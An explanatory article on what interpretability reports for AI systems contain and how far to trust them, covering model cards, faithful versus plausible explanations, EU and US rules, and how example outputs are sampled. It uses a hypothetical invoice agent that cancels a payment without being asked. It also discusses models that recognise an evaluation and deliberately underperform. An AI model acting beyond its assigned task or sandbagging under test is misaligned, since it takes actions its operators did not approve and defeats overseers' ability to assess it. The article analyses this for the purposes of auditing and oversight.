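# Interpretability reports for deployed AI systems: their contents, their examples and explanations, and how far to trust them

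## What an interpretability report is

An interpretability report describes how a deployed AI system behaves, and explains some of its decisions, to people outside the team that built it. It can combine facts about the whole system (its purpose, error rates and known limits) with example inputs and outputs and with reasons for particular decisions. No standard document has this name. Developers and the organisations that use their systems spread these descriptions and explanations over several kinds of document, some of which contain only a small part of them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word "interpretability" for several distinct ideas and that it had no formal technical meaning.

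Writers and readers of an interpretability report have to decide what it should include, how to select that material, and how far to believe it. The last decision is the hardest, because a false explanation can read just as well as a true one.

### Two example systems

Two imaginary cases illustrate these questions. In one, a bank uses a model that takes an applicant's income, debts, record of late payments and other details and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. The bank refuses every application that scores above 0.7, so it refuses an applicant who scores 0.794. The bank is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system; it may have bought the model from a separate developer. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) discusses who needs explanations using a loan application of this kind, and the score of 0.794 comes from a version of the case in *Solving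 the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019).

The other case involves a language model agent, which is a language model connected to software tools so that it can act as well as write. A company asks its agent to compare suppliers' invoices with its orders and list any differences. The agent finds an invoice that looks like a duplicate and cancels the payment without being asked to.

The two cases provide quite different evidence. The loan model has a fixed list of inputs and outputs one number. The agent leaves a transcript, the full record of its run, which includes its instructions, tool calls, outputs and chain of thought (the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer). Someone with access to the model itself can also do white-box analysis, which studies its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).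 If the run was a test, the model may have recognised that it was being tested (evaluation awareness), whether or not it wrote so, and it may behave differently in deployment.

### The documents that do the job

Model cards are among the earliest interpretability reports. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release these one- or two-page records with a trained model, because commercial systems had made systematic errors that came to light only after the systems were in use. Face recognition software, for example, failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. Buyers could not tell in advance for whom a model would fail.

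The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its core is the results for separate groups of people. For example, Mitchell and colleagues' card for a smile detector reports a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, which means that many of the older men the model labels as smiling are not smiling.

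None of the nine sections calls for an explanation of a single decision. Mitchell and colleagues mention interpretability methods, such as maps of the pixels that influenced an image classifier, only among the details a developer might add. A bank with a perfect card for its loan model would know how often the model errs and for which groups, but it could not use the card to explain the score to the applicant who got 0.794. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they wanted outside audits as well.

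A system card is a developer's published description of a model and its safeguards. Some cards cover much more than error rates. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, as a case where the developer analysed internal activations during a safety audit.

A regulator may prescribe by law what the reports it receives must contain, and it need not publish them. An explanation sent to a person, such as the bank's refusal letter, concerns one decision and has one main reader. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, says in *What goes into an explanation?* that the primary aim of explaining an automated or AI-assisted decision is to justify the result to the individual concerned. It adds that organisations should also plan for the staff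 who use the system and the auditors who check it.

Other formats describe datasets, benchmarks or whole services. *EvalCards* (2025) compared model cards with three of these formats and concluded that none is fully suited to reporting tests on general-purpose models. Someone who wanted a full account of the bank's model might therefore need the developer's card, the bank's report to its regulator and the applicant's letter, each written by a different author for a different purpose.

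### Who reads them, and what they need to know

Tomsett and colleagues argue that the useful question is to whom a system is interpretable. They divide the people around a system into six roles. Creators build it, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose records were used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it.

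These people's aims can conflict. A refused applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender worries that an applicant who knows this will game the model. Lipton points out that borrowers can do this by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which improves their debt ratio without making them more able to repay.

Zednik assigns a type of question to each role. A bank teller mostly needs to know *what* the system does: which fields to fill in, how to format a date of birth, and which number to pass on. The employee who makes the decision needs to know that 0.794 means high risk. An examiner needs to find out whether the model has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. The applicant needs to know which facts about her counted, and has little use for how the software stores them. Zednik classes these last three needs as questions about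 *why*, and observes that their answers lie more in the world outside the machine, such as in incomes, birthplaces and repayments, than in its code.

For the five main groups of readers, the questions in the two example cases look roughly like this:

| Reader | The refused loan | The cancelled payment |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Why did the bank refuse me, and what could I change? | Why did my money not arrive, and who can put it right? |
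| Deployer | What does this score mean, and when should staff overrule it? | What else might the agent do with the same access? |
| Regulator | Does the model treat some groups unlawfully? | Did the company set the limits it was obliged to set? |
| Auditor | Do the stated error rates and reasons hold for new applications? | Does the written account match the transcript? |
| Researcher | How does the model turn these inputs into a score? | What happened inside the model before it cancelled? |

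Orgad and colleagues give a similar list, but group policymakers and auditors together as readers who need summaries of the whole system. Summaries suit policymakers better than auditors, because an auditor who has to check a summary also needs the cases it is based on.

Any such list is a rough guide. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), a framework for describing these readers, argues that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they need, and treats roles as fixed. Scales of expertise also leave out what people know from experience. The refused applicant, for example, may be a statistician, and she may also know something about her own finances that nobody at the bank does.

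### One decision or the whole model

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, while a local explanation accounts for one decision. The textbook chapter *Explainability* describes a simple global method, which is to shuffle the values of one input, such as the number of late payments, across all the records and measure how much accuracy the model loses. A large loss means the model relies heavily on that input.

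The result may be a poor guide to any single case. Late payments could matter most across the bank's customers, but the refused applicant has never paid late, and her score might come almost entirely from her debts. Her letter therefore needs a local explanation, which covers a single decision. Feature attribution, a common form, gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have changed the decision, for instance that with 4,000 pounds less debt she would have scored below 0.7. Both can be correct for the same refusal and still mention different facts, so whoever writes the letter has to choose what to include.

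Neither form shows that the refusal was right. *Explainability* distinguishes explanation from justification, a narrative composed after a decision to show that it fits a set of rules. It notes that different justifications may support opposite decisions on the same facts. This is hard to reconcile with the ICO's stated aim of justifying results to individuals. A bank could convincingly justify a refusal from its lending policy without explaining what the model computed.

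### Models that people can read, and explanations after the fact

Some models are small enough to read directly. The same chapter describes a scorecard that predicts whether police will arrest a released prisoner again. A judge can check its predictions by hand, because it uses only three facts: age at release, number of earlier arrests, and whether any of them was for a misdemeanour. A 26-year-old woman with three earlier arrests, including one for a misdemeanour, gets one point. That is below the threshold, so the scorecard predicts no new arrest. At 23, she would have crossed the threshold, and it would have predicted a new arrest.

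Nobody can read a large neural network directly, so people use post-hoc explanations, which they compute after the fact. One way is to train a simple model to imitate the complex model's outputs, and then read the simple model.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when much is at stake, developers should stop explaining black-box models and build readable ones instead. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the same model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It requires more than 130 factors, but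 a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted equally well.

Others are less confident. *Explainability* reports that simple models are usually expected to be less accurate on many problems, or at least harder to build. Lipton adds that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. For example, researchers took attention, a component of language models that weights some words above others, to be a readable record of the model's reasoning until later work cast doubt on this.

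Rudin's case is strong for the bank. Income, debts and late payments are the kind of data she has in mind, and Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, a comparatively simple method, and gave interpretability as a reason. Her advice is of little use for the agent, because no one has a three-rule substitute for a language model.

### Faithful and plausible

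Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing a reader finds it. An explanation can have either without the other. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) gives the example of an explanation that accurately describes the process using long lists of numerical features. It is faithful, but no human could interpret it, so it is of no use to a doctor.

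The opposite case is more dangerous, as an example from Rudin shows. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history as inputs but not race, though both inputs correlate with race in the data. Someone who builds an imitation of such a model could arrive at the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". The rule reproduces the model's predictions fairly well, and anyone who already suspects the model of bias will find it credible, but it is a false account of what the model computes. Rudin suspects that journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, though the tool is secret and she claims only that it may not depend on race beyond those correlations. Even if she is right, the tool may still be unfair, because a model that never sees race can make more errors against one group.

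Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning, and conclude that this combination may be the worst of all. Language models can easily produce such explanations. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training on vast amounts of human writing, and then on human feedback, makes models good at giving reasons that sound right, with no guarantee that the reasons match what happened inside the model. If the agent's chain of thought reads "this invoice is a duplicate, so I should protect the company from paying twice", many managers would be satisfied, even though the sentence may not describe what led to the cancellation.

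Readers cannot tell whether an explanation accurately describes how a model works by studying the explanation more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation shown to be accurate because it improves people's decisions. Their example is a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not show how the model reached its answers.

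Simulatability, a stricter standard, is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. (Lipton uses the word differently, for a model simple enough to work through in one's head.) An explanation can do well on this standard without being faithful. Rudin's false rule about race would do fairly well because it tracks the model's predictions.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that the results vary between tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness is an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would prefer researchers to measure *how* faithful a method is for a given model and task,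 or for a given region of inputs. Under this approach, the bank might find that its explanations are faithful for salaried applicants but much less so for self-employed ones, and a useful report would include both findings.

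## What reports must contain and what published ones do contain

No single law sets out what an interpretability report must contain. Developers of the largest general-purpose models, such as the one behind the invoice agent, have duties that mostly concern descriptions, test results and risks. Organisations that make decisions about people, such as the bank that refused the loan, mostly have to give reasons. Voluntary guidance fills only some of the gaps.

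### General-purpose models: the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts, sets out one way to meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years.

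The Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may use other means to show that they comply with the Act. The duties themselves took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

A company that signs the Code commits to writing a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it, and how it differs from the company's other models. It also covers how people use the model and which versions are available, because two versions can have different safeguards. The company must also state which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. It must provide the system prompt, which is the text a model receives before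 a user's first message.

This statement of intended behaviour gives an auditor something to compare with a transcript. Suppose the specification for the model behind the invoice agent ranks explicit instructions above the model's own guess at what the company would like. Cancelling the payment then departed from the specification. Without a specification, an auditor could establish only that the result surprised the company. The developer's report would still omit the instructions that the company probably wrote when it set up the agent. The Code applies to model providers, not to the systems that other firms build with their models.

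Measure 7.3 requires the company to report every evaluation result that matters for understanding the systemic risks, how it ran and scored the tests, what it did to draw out the model's full abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores where a comparison applies. It must add at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that readers can interpret the results independently. If particular transcripts (the Code calls them trajectories) add materially to the understanding of a risk, the company must include them too. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can request a larger random sample afterwards.

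Random selection prevents a company from showing only its best cases, but five samples will usually miss a rare behaviour. The measure requires samples only from tests, not from ordinary use, so they would not include a payment that an agent cancelled at a customer's office.

In the Model Report, the company also has to explain why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also describes the limits of its safeguards. The Code's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to identify. In a further example, the AI Office may need to know if humans find a new model's chain of thought harder to read, because some safeguards depend on people being able to read it. For its most capable models, the company must send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions,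 such as when the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed.

None of this explains an individual decision. The Code comes closest in its rules on serious incidents, such as a death, a major cybersecurity breach or serious harm to property. A wrongly cancelled invoice would hardly qualify. After a serious incident, a company that signed the Code must provide a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The company must report its model's involvement in a death within ten days, but it has up to 60 days after resolving the incident to submit the final report, which includes the causes.

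The public may see very little of this material. The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk results and the safeguards, but it need not include the random samples. Researchers outside the AI Office may therefore be unable to check whether the samples support the company's conclusions.

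Companies can already consult examples of the internal policies behind such reports. One is *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It sets out a framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code and also on California's law on frontier AI, and includes a section on what a model report should contain.

### Decisions about people in Europe

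The bank's loan model falls under different articles of the AI Act, because the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the developer of such a system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer must supply instructions for use that give the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that may create risks, the measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

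These instructions resemble Mitchell and colleagues' model card, but the law requires them. They also go a little further towards explanation, because they must describe any technical features that help explain the system's output. This requirement applies only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly oblige a developer to build an explanation function. The instructions are mainly for the bank, and the applicant may never see them.

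Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to an explanation. It covers a deployer's decision based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank could perhaps explain the system's role by writing that the model's score determined the outcome and that no employee reviewed it. The main elements of the decision, such as the bank's threshold, are harder to identify because they may differ from the main elements of the model's computation.

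The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Article 13 is one of the postponed duties. It is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed too, because it depends on the same list of high-risk systems but is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies.

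An applicant in the EU can already use an older right. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this required. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of the question in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not be relied on to pay.

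The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. It ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the computation would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

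The Court demanded the principles *actually applied*, which is close to demanding faithfulness, but then accepted a form of explanation that leaves out most of the model. A counterfactual can be true of the model's outputs without revealing anything about the other inputs that raised the applicant's score. This omission matters a great deal to an applicant who suspects that the model penalised her for a foreign birthplace, though it may not matter to one who wants to borrow next year.

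The agency had also objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. An official can therefore read material that the customer cannot, much as the AI Office can under the Code.

The two European rights overlap, but the GDPR right applies mainly to solely automated decisions, whereas Article 86 can also cover a decision that an employee made based on the system's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person refused by a fully automated system is likely to rely mainly on the GDPR.

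### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or that the refusal followed the lender's internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

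Of all the rules here, this one comes closest to a legal test of whether the explanation for a single decision is faithful. A lender breaks it by giving a reason that played no part in the score, even if the reason is plausible. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Too much debt in relation to income" would be enough, with no indication of how much debt would be acceptable.

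When a lender uses a scoring system, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. The lender can, for example, pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These methods can rank the reasons differently. Suppose more points are better, and an applicant has 10 points for debts and 22 for income. If people who only just passed average 25 and 32, she is 15 short on debts and 10 short on income, so debts come first. If all applicants average 30 and 45, she is 20 short on debts and 23 short on income, so income comes first. Both letters would be lawful and accurate, but she might respond to them quite differently.

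This method assumes that the system gives each factor its own points. A neural network does not, so a lender that uses one has to estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed this problem in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Under the circular, lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and they may not use a model too opaque for them to do so. A later circular, 2023-03, warned lenders against ticking the nearest entry on the CFPB's sample form when it did not reflect the real reason.

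Neither circular is in force as guidance. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the circular on complex algorithms to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), an accounting firm's summary, also lists the circular on sample forms. The Bureau announced all 67 withdrawals in its official notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a law firm's summary, the Bureau reasoned that guidance that goes beyond the statutes is unlawful, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if doing so reduces the burden of compliance.

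The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. A circular interprets a rule and cannot create or repeal one, so lenders must still give specific reasons, however complex their models are. But lenders and borrowers no longer have the Bureau's plain statement that a model's complexity is no excuse. The National Consumer Law Center explains how lawyers for borrowers can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). A lender's lawyer would presumably reply that the agency no longer endorses them.

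### Guidance and templates

The laws leave open what counts as a clear or meaningful explanation. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, observe that few regulations define a sufficient explanation and most do not specify how to evaluate one. Voluntary guidance is meant to fill this gap.

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, described six types of explanation for people affected by a decision. A *rationale* explanation gives the reasons for the decision in non-technical language. A *responsibility* explanation identifies who developed and runs the system and whom to contact for a human review. A *data* explanation covers which data the organisation used and how. A *fairness* explanation covers the steps the organisation took against bias and whether it treated the person equitably. A *safety and performance*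 explanation covers the steps it took to make the system accurate and secure. An *impact* explanation covers the effects on the person and on society that the organisation has considered.

Only the first of these, the rationale, is an explanation in the sense most researchers use. The bank could provide the other five without access to its model's internals. Those five are useful to a reader such as the refused applicant, who may care more about whom to phone than about feature attributions. But five well-written sections can also distract readers from an empty one on rationale.

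The guidance separates information about process from information about outcome within each type of explanation. For fairness, a process-based explanation describes how the bank checked its model for bias before using it, and an outcome-based one compares the applicant's treatment with that of similar people. The distinction is useful to auditors because a bank can follow an excellent process and still treat an applicant badly.

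Ramachandram and colleagues at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, propose a template for organisations rather than applicants. It has six sections: model overview, interpretability approach, technical implementation, evaluation results, stakeholder assessment, and compliance documentation. In the approach section, the organisation says whether it uses a readable model or post-hoc explanations, justifies that choice, and matches each method to a purpose. For example, a bank might write that it shuffles inputs to understand the whole model and uses feature attributions to write refusal letters.

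The paper also lists twelve elements that every report should document, several of which have no counterpart in the laws above. The organisation should report how faithful and stable its explanations are, alongside the usual accuracy figures. It should also give the results of studies with real users, including whether the explanations led them to trust the system to the right degree. It should describe how it will detect changes in its explanations over time, since retraining a model can make an old explanation method misleading, and state when explanations may be incomplete or wrong.

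This is the most direct treatment of reliability in any of these documents, but the paper describes only the first two of the template's six sections in detail. Its worked example, a system that helps radiologists look for lung cancer in chest X-rays, has no entry for stakeholder assessment, the section that would record what the radiologists need. None of the twelve elements is a sample explanation, so an organisation could complete the whole template without showing a reader one explained decision.

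### A combined table of contents

The Code provides sample outputs without explanations of them, the laws on decisions provide explanations without evidence that they are accurate, and Ramachandram and colleagues' template covers accuracy without examples. Together they make a fairly complete list:

| Item | Contents | Where it comes from | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and versions | Purpose, expected uses, versions and how they differ | EU Code, 7.1; AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer |
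| Intended behaviour | Principles, ranking of instructions, refusals, system prompt | EU Code, 7.1 | Auditor |
| Data | How the developer trained the model; which personal data a decision used | EU Code, 7.1; ICO (data) | Regulator, affected person |
| Test results | Scores, methods, human baselines, results for separate groups | EU Code, 7.3; AI Act, Article 13 | Auditor |
| Example inputs and outputs | Random samples from each test, and transcripts that matter for a risk | EU Code, 7.3 | Auditor, researcher |
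| Reasons for single decisions | Principal factors, and changes that would have altered the result | GDPR; AI Act, Article 86; Regulation B; ICO (rationale) | Affected person |
| Reliability of explanations | Method, faithfulness and stability, studies with users | Ramachandram and colleagues | Auditor, researcher |
| Limits and safeguards | Known failures, protective measures and their weaknesses | EU Code, 7.3; AI Act, Article 13; ICO (safety and performance) | Deployer |
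| Fairness and impact | Steps against bias, effects on the person and on society | ICO (fairness, impact) | Affected person, regulator |
| Responsibility and review | Who runs the system, who can overrule it, whom to contact | ICO (responsibility); AI Act, Article 13 | Affected person |
| Outside checks | External evaluators' reports and the access they had | EU Code, 7.3 and 7.4 | Regulator |
| Changes and incidents | Changelog, reasons for updates, causes of serious incidents | EU Code, 7.6 and 9.2 | Regulator, deployer |

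Nobody should put all of this in one document. The refused applicant needs the reasons, the responsible contact and perhaps a short statement about fairness, which would be hard to find among twelve sections. It matters more that the documents refer to the same version of the model. If the bank's letter explains a score from a version that the developer replaced in March, and the auditor's test results come from its replacement, neither document can be used to check the other.

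The list also shows who depends on whom. A bank that buys its model can write the reasons for a refusal only if the developer has given it a way to compute them. An auditor can judge the reliability of those reasons only with access to both the bank's letters and the developer's model. The applicant has no contract with the developer. A rule that binds only the bank or only the developer will often leave the other free to withhold something the reader needs.

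### What developers publish

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most models with many downloads had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, so buyers often couldn't learn from a card which people the model would fail for.

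The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. Good documentation may therefore benefit developers somewhat, though the experiment was small. The study predates the current generation of models and mostly covers open models that anyone can download, but it is still a useful record of what developers leave out when no one requires them to fill in a section.

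The main survey of what the companies behind the best-known models disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, with an average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came in the middle, which the researchers read as a sign that large companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October 2026, treats it as current.

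The average fell steeply from 58 in 2024, partly because the Index itself changed. The researchers replaced or tightened many indicators and scored four companies for the first time, all with low results. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, and the other two new companies are the ones that scored 14. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49.

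Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they once published. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, although IBM and Writer improved considerably. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to collect the information themselves.

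Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on the indicators for basic model information, including size and architecture. The Code's Model Report must describe the architecture, so the AI Office may be receiving facts that these companies do not publish. Most companies disclosed test results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap can make a score meaningless, because the model may have memorised the answers.

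The Index gives much less information about explanations. Its 100 indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompt and whether users can see the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. None concerns the accuracy of that text, the reasons for individual outputs, random samples of outputs, or analysis of a model's activations, so a company could score 100 without publishing an explanation of any output. IBM's score of 95 is therefore strong evidence that IBM discloses a lot about how it builds and distributes its models, but it is not evidence about whether a customer could find out why one of them produced a particular answer.

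### Whether the law should require white-box analysis

Nothing in the table requires a developer to study its model's activations. Some researchers think the law should require this, and others think it is too early for such a law.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument for delaying an interpretability mandate. He wanted the research to speed up, and hoped that developers would eventually examine a new model much as a doctor examines a patient with a brain scan. But he considered the methods too undeveloped to require by law, and thought it unclear what a law should tell companies to do. He preferred a law that makes companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which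 behaved more responsibly.

The objection about content is serious. Suppose a law required every developer to submit an analysis of activations for each new model. If no one can yet say when such an analysis is complete or correct, a developer could comply with a few attractive diagrams, and the regulator would have no basis for rejecting them. The law might do harm by giving official approval to plausible but false explanations. Developers might also keep using the method named in the law even after researchers had found a better one. Amodei leads a company that the mandate would bind, so his argument deserves close scrutiny, but its merits don't depend on his position.

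The case for a requirement starts from the weakness of tests that look only at outputs. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. If a model can do that, a good test score and five random samples may reflect behaviour that it shows only to examiners. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with access to a model's weights and activations can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, look for the causes of a failure, and retrain the model slightly to see which abilities it has hidden. The paper acknowledges that such access could leak valuable secrets, and proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises.

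Their proposal avoids much of Amodei's objection because it concerns access rather than results. A law can give qualified auditors access without specifying which methods they must use or what they must find. As the methods improve, auditors can learn more under the same law.

The Code already requires signatories to give their evaluation teams, and in most cases independent outside evaluators, adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations and chains of thought. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, so a company cannot refuse access just because it is inconvenient. But the company still makes the first judgement about what is necessary, and it may cite security as a reason for giving less. The Model Report must describe the access evaluators had, so the AI Office can at least see where a company refused it.

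Amodei's alternative depends on companies competing to disclose more, and the evidence that they will is weak. Five months after his essay, Anthropic published an analysis of internal activations in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though no law required it to. But over the same period participation in the Transparency Index collapsed, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics they score. These findings count against relying on goodwill, but they do not refute Amodei, because they concern general transparency and he proposed that the law should require disclosure.

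The argument is different for predictive models, because a readable substitute often exists. Rudin considers a rule that would ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker rule that would require an organisation introducing a black-box model to report how accurate a readable one would have been. The bank could easily follow the weaker rule by training a small scorecard on the same records and publishing both error rates. Its regulator could then ask what applicants gain from the black-box model.

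## How example inputs and outputs are selected

A report can print only a tiny share of a system's inputs and outputs, so readers need to know how its author chose which ones to include. Suppose the invoice agent did something nobody had asked for in 200 of its 20,000 runs (1%). A report with ten transcripts could show unrequested cancellations in all of them or in none. The transcripts would be genuine, but either report would mislead a reader who took them as typical.

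Authors can choose examples in at least eight ways:

| Selection rule | What the examples can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | How often common behaviours occur | Rare behaviours, unless the sample is large |
| Random draw within each group or use | Rates for small groups, and an overall rate after reweighting | An overall rate, if nobody knows the groups' sizes |
| Typical and untypical cases | The range of inputs the system receives | How often the system errs |
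| A small set that covers the model's main reasons | Which inputs the model relies on most | Reasons that affect few people |
| Cases near the decision threshold | Which small differences change a decision | How the model treats clear cases |
| Known failures | Whether an old fault persists | New faults, or how often the old one occurs in use |
| Worst cases found by search | That a failure is possible, and how bad it can be | How often it occurs |
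| Hand-picked illustrations | What a behaviour looks like | How common it is |

### Random draws

A simple random draw gives every case in a pool the same chance of selection. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent draws all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The EU Code of Practice requires at least five samples for each evaluation. Five samples have a 41% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 10% of cases, and a 4.9% chance of including one that occurs in 1%. At the 1% rate, about 95 out of 100 such reports on the invoice agent would show five clean runs.

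The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate of a behaviour that doesn't appear in the samples. If an agent takes unrequested actions 45% of the time, five samples still have about a 5% chance of showing none, because (1 − 0.45)^5 ≈ 0.05. Five clean samples therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 45%, which is almost no reassurance. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% behaviour, a reader needs 299 samples. Combining samples from different evaluations may not help. Twenty evaluations with five samples each give 100 samples, but if the behaviour appears only in tests that involve payments, and only one evaluation involves them, just five of the 100 could reveal it.

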